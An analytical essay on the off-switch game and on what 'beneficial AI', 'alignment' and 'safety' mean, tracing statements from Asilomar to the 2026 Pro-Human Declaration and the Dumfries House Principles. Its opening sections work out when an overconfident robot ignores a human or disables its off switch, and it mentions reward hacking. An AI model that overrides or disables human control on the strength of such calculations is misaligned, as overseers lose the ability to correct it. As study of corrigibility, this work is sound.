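Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*. With an error rate of 10%, that is 5, still well above the 2 from acting at once. At 40% the two are equal, and beyond that the robot should ignore the human. In this example, the robot prefers waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad.

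Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the same calculation would lead a robot to ignore a competent adult whom it had wrongly judged incompetent.

To study human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called these assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of uncertainty and human error. The choice depends on only five statistics. Human error therefore remains a problem for the approach even without the bell curve.

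A robot that is wrongly certain is more dangerous. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 and the human errs 5% of the time. Waiting would be worth 5.5 on average, but the robot goes ahead and gets 2. A completely certain robot has no reason to wait for anyone who is less than perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the human sends the robot messages about their preferences. In that model, a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too sure what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

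Designers could make the robot doubt itself more, but that can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what happens when a robot gets an imprecise reading of a customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the imprecision of the reading. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. So designers need to know how wrong the robot is likely to be to give it the right amount of doubt.

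The model also assumes that the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because a robot that learns from human behaviour in general has many other sources.

Conflict between people's preferences is a different kind of problem, because better information does not solve it. The game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second for future work. Suppose an action is worth +10 to one neighbour and −6 to another, and the robot knows both figures. If it defers to whoever holds the switch, the result depends on which neighbour that is. If it adds the figures up, it gets +4 and goes ahead. But adding them assumes that both figures are on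 the same scale, and that it is fair for one neighbour to lose so that the other gains. This is the consequentialism that Lin noticed in the word "beneficial".

Russell's slides list "nasty" and "heterogeneous" among the human traits that make the work hard. Lin similarly argued, about principle 6 on safety, that it is not enough to build AI that matches whatever values somebody specifies, because some people's values are bad. A robot could be provably beneficial to its owner and terrible for everyone else. If the human in the game is the head of Rehbein's regime, the weapon that kills dissidents counts as provably beneficial.

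## "Beneficial AI" against "AI safety" and "AI alignment"

A robot that serves its owner perfectly but harms everyone else shows how "beneficial AI" can differ from "AI alignment" and "AI safety." Tegmark described a larger version of this case in the interview that Davey published. He imagined owning all the world's AI technology and sharing nothing it produced, so that people starved. This could happen without any of his machines malfunctioning or disobeying. Someone who works on "beneficial AI" has to count this as a failure, but someone who works on "AI alignment" or "AI safety" might not, depending on how they define the term.

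### Where the names came from

Yudkowsky coined the oldest of the names, "friendly AI", around 2001 for a superintelligent machine that reliably acts on human values. "Friendly" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to the machine's personality. In 2008 he wrote that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while accepting that their designs may have flaws and that the machine will change as it learns. He suggested that the machine follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Tegmark's owner would fail that test, since a well-informed humanity would hardly choose to starve. But Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that rapidly improves itself, and the idea is little help with layoffs or liability for self-driving cars.

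"Alignment" began to replace "friendly" in about 2014. Russell wrote of intelligence aligned with human values that year, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, called their research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The word sounds more like engineering, but it leaves open whose goals the system should share. Russell and Soares meant humanity's. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defined alignment as building systems that are motivated to help "a human principal" achieve their goals. The principal is whoever the system works for, so Tegmark's machines are perfectly aligned under this definition. The definition also makes the problem more manageable, because engineers can study whether a system does what one person wants without first settling what everyone should want.

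People already spoke of "AI safety" before 2016, FLI among them, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that year by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, gave the term a technical programme. Its five problems were:

- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted
- oversight of tasks that people cannot afford to check closely
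- safe exploration while a system learns
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Researchers could work on all five with the systems they had, whatever they thought about superintelligence. But most are ways a machine can do something its designers did not intend, and Tegmark's machines do exactly what he wants. They are unsafe only if "safety" covers every harm AI causes, including harm its owner chose.

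In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark used the term "beneficial-AI movement" for people who think superhuman AI may well arrive this century and that a good outcome will take work. He contrasted them with "digital utopians", who expect things to go well anyway, and with sceptics who think such machines are too remote to worry about. The term therefore described an opinion about the future more than a field of research. He often called the research itself "safety". In one answer to Conn, he complained that almost no money went into making sure AI would be beneficial and asked people to fund "AI safety research".

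| Name | Early users | What it takes in | What it tends to leave out | Does Tegmark's owner pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Yudkowsky | Superintelligence that acts on human values | Present-day systems, jobs, law | No |
| AI alignment | Russell, Soares | The match between a system's goals and what people want | On the narrow definition, everyone except the principal | Yes, if the system only has to match its owner's goals |
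| AI safety | FLI, Amodei and colleagues | Harm, from accidents to extinction | On the narrow definition, harm from systems that work as intended | Yes, if only accidents count |
| Beneficial AI | Tegmark, Russell, FLI | All of the above, plus economics and law | Very little, so it gives researchers little guidance | No |

### Arguments over "beneficial"

One argument for "beneficial" is that it attracts researchers who dislike talk of doom. Tegmark told Conn about an imaginary student. He asks her where she wants to be in 20 years, and she replies that she may have cancer or may have been run over by a tractor. He thought people who discuss only the dangers of AI plan just as badly. Using the word "beneficial" requires them to say what they want. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, has likewise recommended presenting AI researchers in a positive light, and warned against implying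 that they do not want to build beneficial systems. The Research Goal principle only half meets that standard, because "not undirected intelligence" can sound like an accusation.

The other argument for the term "beneficial AI" is its broader scope. Tegmark said that if machines did all the work, somebody would still have to decide how to distribute what they produced, and people would still need some purpose in life. He did not think "tech geeks" like himself should settle either question. Economists and lawyers more obviously belong in a project called "beneficial AI" than in one called "AI alignment".

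The main argument against the word "beneficial" is that it is vague enough for any company to apply to its product, whether that is an AI tutor or Rehbein's autonomous weapon. "Safe" and "aligned" can be abused too, and critics use the word "safetywashing" for passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. But an engineer can at least test whether a system resists a particular attack or follows an instruction. Testing whether it is beneficial requires following its effects through a whole society and deciding how to weigh them.

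Evans and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they looked for a standard to stop AI systems from lying. They considered forbidding only harmful falsehoods, but decided against it because a judge would have to trace a statement's effects long after the system made it, and might miss people it harmed indirectly. They instead proposed a standard based on the statement itself. A system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

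Evans and colleagues still use "beneficial" in their appendix on the "Beneficial AI Landscape", which covers transparency, explainability, cooperation and alignment as separate strands of research. The word seems to me most useful this way, as a label for a group of projects that each have a more precise goal. Truthfulness also protects people whom narrow alignment leaves out. A sales system aligned with its owner might lie to customers whenever lies sell more. A truthfulness standard would forbid that, but it would not stop an honest system from helping its owner hoard everything.

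### Choosing a narrower goal

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is narrower in scope than the 2015 priorities paper, which ranged from unemployment to superintelligence. Critch and Krueger judged research by whether it could help prevent human extinction. They chose extinction over catastrophe in general because it is more concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They wrote almost entirely about risk, since researchers already tend to advertise the benefits of their work, and they set aside many social issues without judging them unimportant.

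Critch and Krueger's work is more relevant to Tegmark's owner than its narrow goal suggests. They sorted 29 research directions by how many people and how many AI systems they involve. Alignment in the narrow sense concerns one person and one system. Tegmark's case involves one owner and many other people, and Critch and Krueger doubted that research on the one-to-one case would be enough. They also listed the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely, and argued that today's questions about fairness and accountability could become questions of survival once AI is powerful enough. However, they counted poverty only as a possible route to extinction, so the case would fall outside their objective if the owner fed everybody just enough to survive.

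Critch and Krueger also discussed the possible harmful side effects of every research direction they recommended. They wrote that including only research without such effects would have left "a very empty document". A researcher following the Research Goal principle therefore cannot simply pick beneficial projects from a list, because the same result may help or harm depending on who uses it and when.

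### Safety and ethics as separate fields

"Beneficial" was broad enough to cover both people who worry about superintelligence and people who worry about biased or unaccountable systems. In practice the two groups mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

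Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Random pairing would give about 51%, so the divide is real. But 2,328 of these authors, just over half, had a mixed record. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation has only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out or put each of them on one side. Either choice makes the group in the middle look smaller than it is.

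Their claim that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the sides. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, and has little to do with safety or ethics. Another of their measures shows a clearer gap, with five steps of co-authorship connecting 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

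Roytburg and Miller link the divide to two complaints. Critics of safety research object that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Critics of ethics research object that engineers cannot easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model. The study leaves out preprints and citations. It also cannot show whether a better name would have helped, since departments, funders and conferences also keep people apart. Roytburg and Miller wrote the paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Russell. He had once hoped "beneficial" would describe the whole field, but the association's name uses both "safe" and "ethical".

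### OpenAI's mission

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders said they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. Its 2018 Charter gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and defined the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

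In early 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission, which is true of its tax filings. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 uses the Charter's wording instead, which omits both "safely" and the clause about money. But the Charter's mission sentence never contained "safely", and elsewhere the Charter commits OpenAI to trying to build AGI that is "safe and beneficial", so the new filing is poor evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about safety that year. The clause about money matters more to the case of Tegmark's owner, because it was the only part of the sentence that limited what OpenAI might do for profit.

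### FLI turns from aims to limits

FLI gradually stopped relying on the word "beneficial". The signatories of its March 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They quoted Asilomar principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with suitable care, rather than principle 1. They wanted developers to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", a list that does not include "beneficial".

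In October 2025 FLI went further and organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had also signed the 2017 principles.

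The same condition appears in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released on 4 March. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings, and several of these principles revise the Asilomar ones.

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research should aim at beneficial intelligence (1) | Developers should give priority to real problems and "authentic value" |
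| Delegation | People choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI (16) | Almost the same wording |
| Prosperity | Broad sharing of the wealth AI creates (15) | The same, plus no monopolies and no bailouts |
| Failures | People should be able to find out why a system did harm (7) | They should also be able to find out who is responsible |
| Developers | A moral responsibility for how people use their systems (9) | Legal liability, with criminal penalties for executives in some cases |
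| Self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures (22) | No systems that can improve themselves autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Only for the benefit of all humanity (23) | Prohibited until the conditions on safety and public support are met |

Human control and shared prosperity are almost unchanged. The biggest changes are in the last three rows, where advice to developers became rules that a legislature could enact. The declaration does not state a purpose for AI research, and it does not use the words "beneficial" or "alignment". Its principles against monopolies and for shared prosperity address Tegmark's owner directly, without requiring a definition of "beneficial". But they also contain vague terms, and someone would still have to decide what counts as "broadly" and when scientists have reached a consensus.

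The drafters changed as well. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) reports that the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The document version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates that meeting to 26–28 January. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Tegmark helped coordinate the project. AI researchers and technology executives had dominated the programme at Asilomar. The supporters Hardin listed for the declaration included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Bengio and Russell endorsed both lists of principles. As far as the published names show, few of the company leaders who signed in 2017 did the same, although DeepMind co-founder Mustafa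 Suleyman signed the declaration.

By 5 December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. The Asilomar principles were signed by 5,720 people, but the totals are not comparable because FLI asked for "prominent individuals" this time. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so signing is no more exact a commitment than before. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added its own statement, in which it called for workers to have a say in how companies develop AI and rejected the idea that adoption is inevitable.

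The new coalition addresses part of Blue and Hogan's complaint about who attended Asilomar. Meredith Whittaker, whom they had wrongly listed as absent, is among the endorsers. FLI also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. That result is unsurprising, since most people would rather control a machine than not, and answering a survey about a text gives people less say than helping to write it.

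### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies were much more involved in a list published on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose people took part. The Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman reported in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that the companies had agreed to the principles. The announcement lists no signatories, so it is safer to say that the companies helped to write them.

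The first principle calls AI "an essential engine of human progress". *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the rest: AI must serve people and the environment, developers should be cautious at the frontier, humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The guidelines also mention "potential existential risks", according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026). None of the ten headings prohibits anything, and the foundation did not intend them as a system of regulation. The owner Tegmark describes would violate the principle on fair sharing but face no penalty. In this respect, the ten principles are closer to the Asilomar principles than to FLI's declaration of nine months earlier.

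Hassabis, who signed the 2017 list, phrased his view much like the Research Goal principle. He wanted people to build AI as a tool for science and progress, "not as an unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". His contrast is clearer than the original because "unaccountable" and "fully autonomous" describe the machine and its relation to people, while "undirected" could describe either the machine or the research. Russell's response was less like the 2017 principles. According to The New Statesman, he told reporters that companies could not go on acting as if they get to decide what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings.
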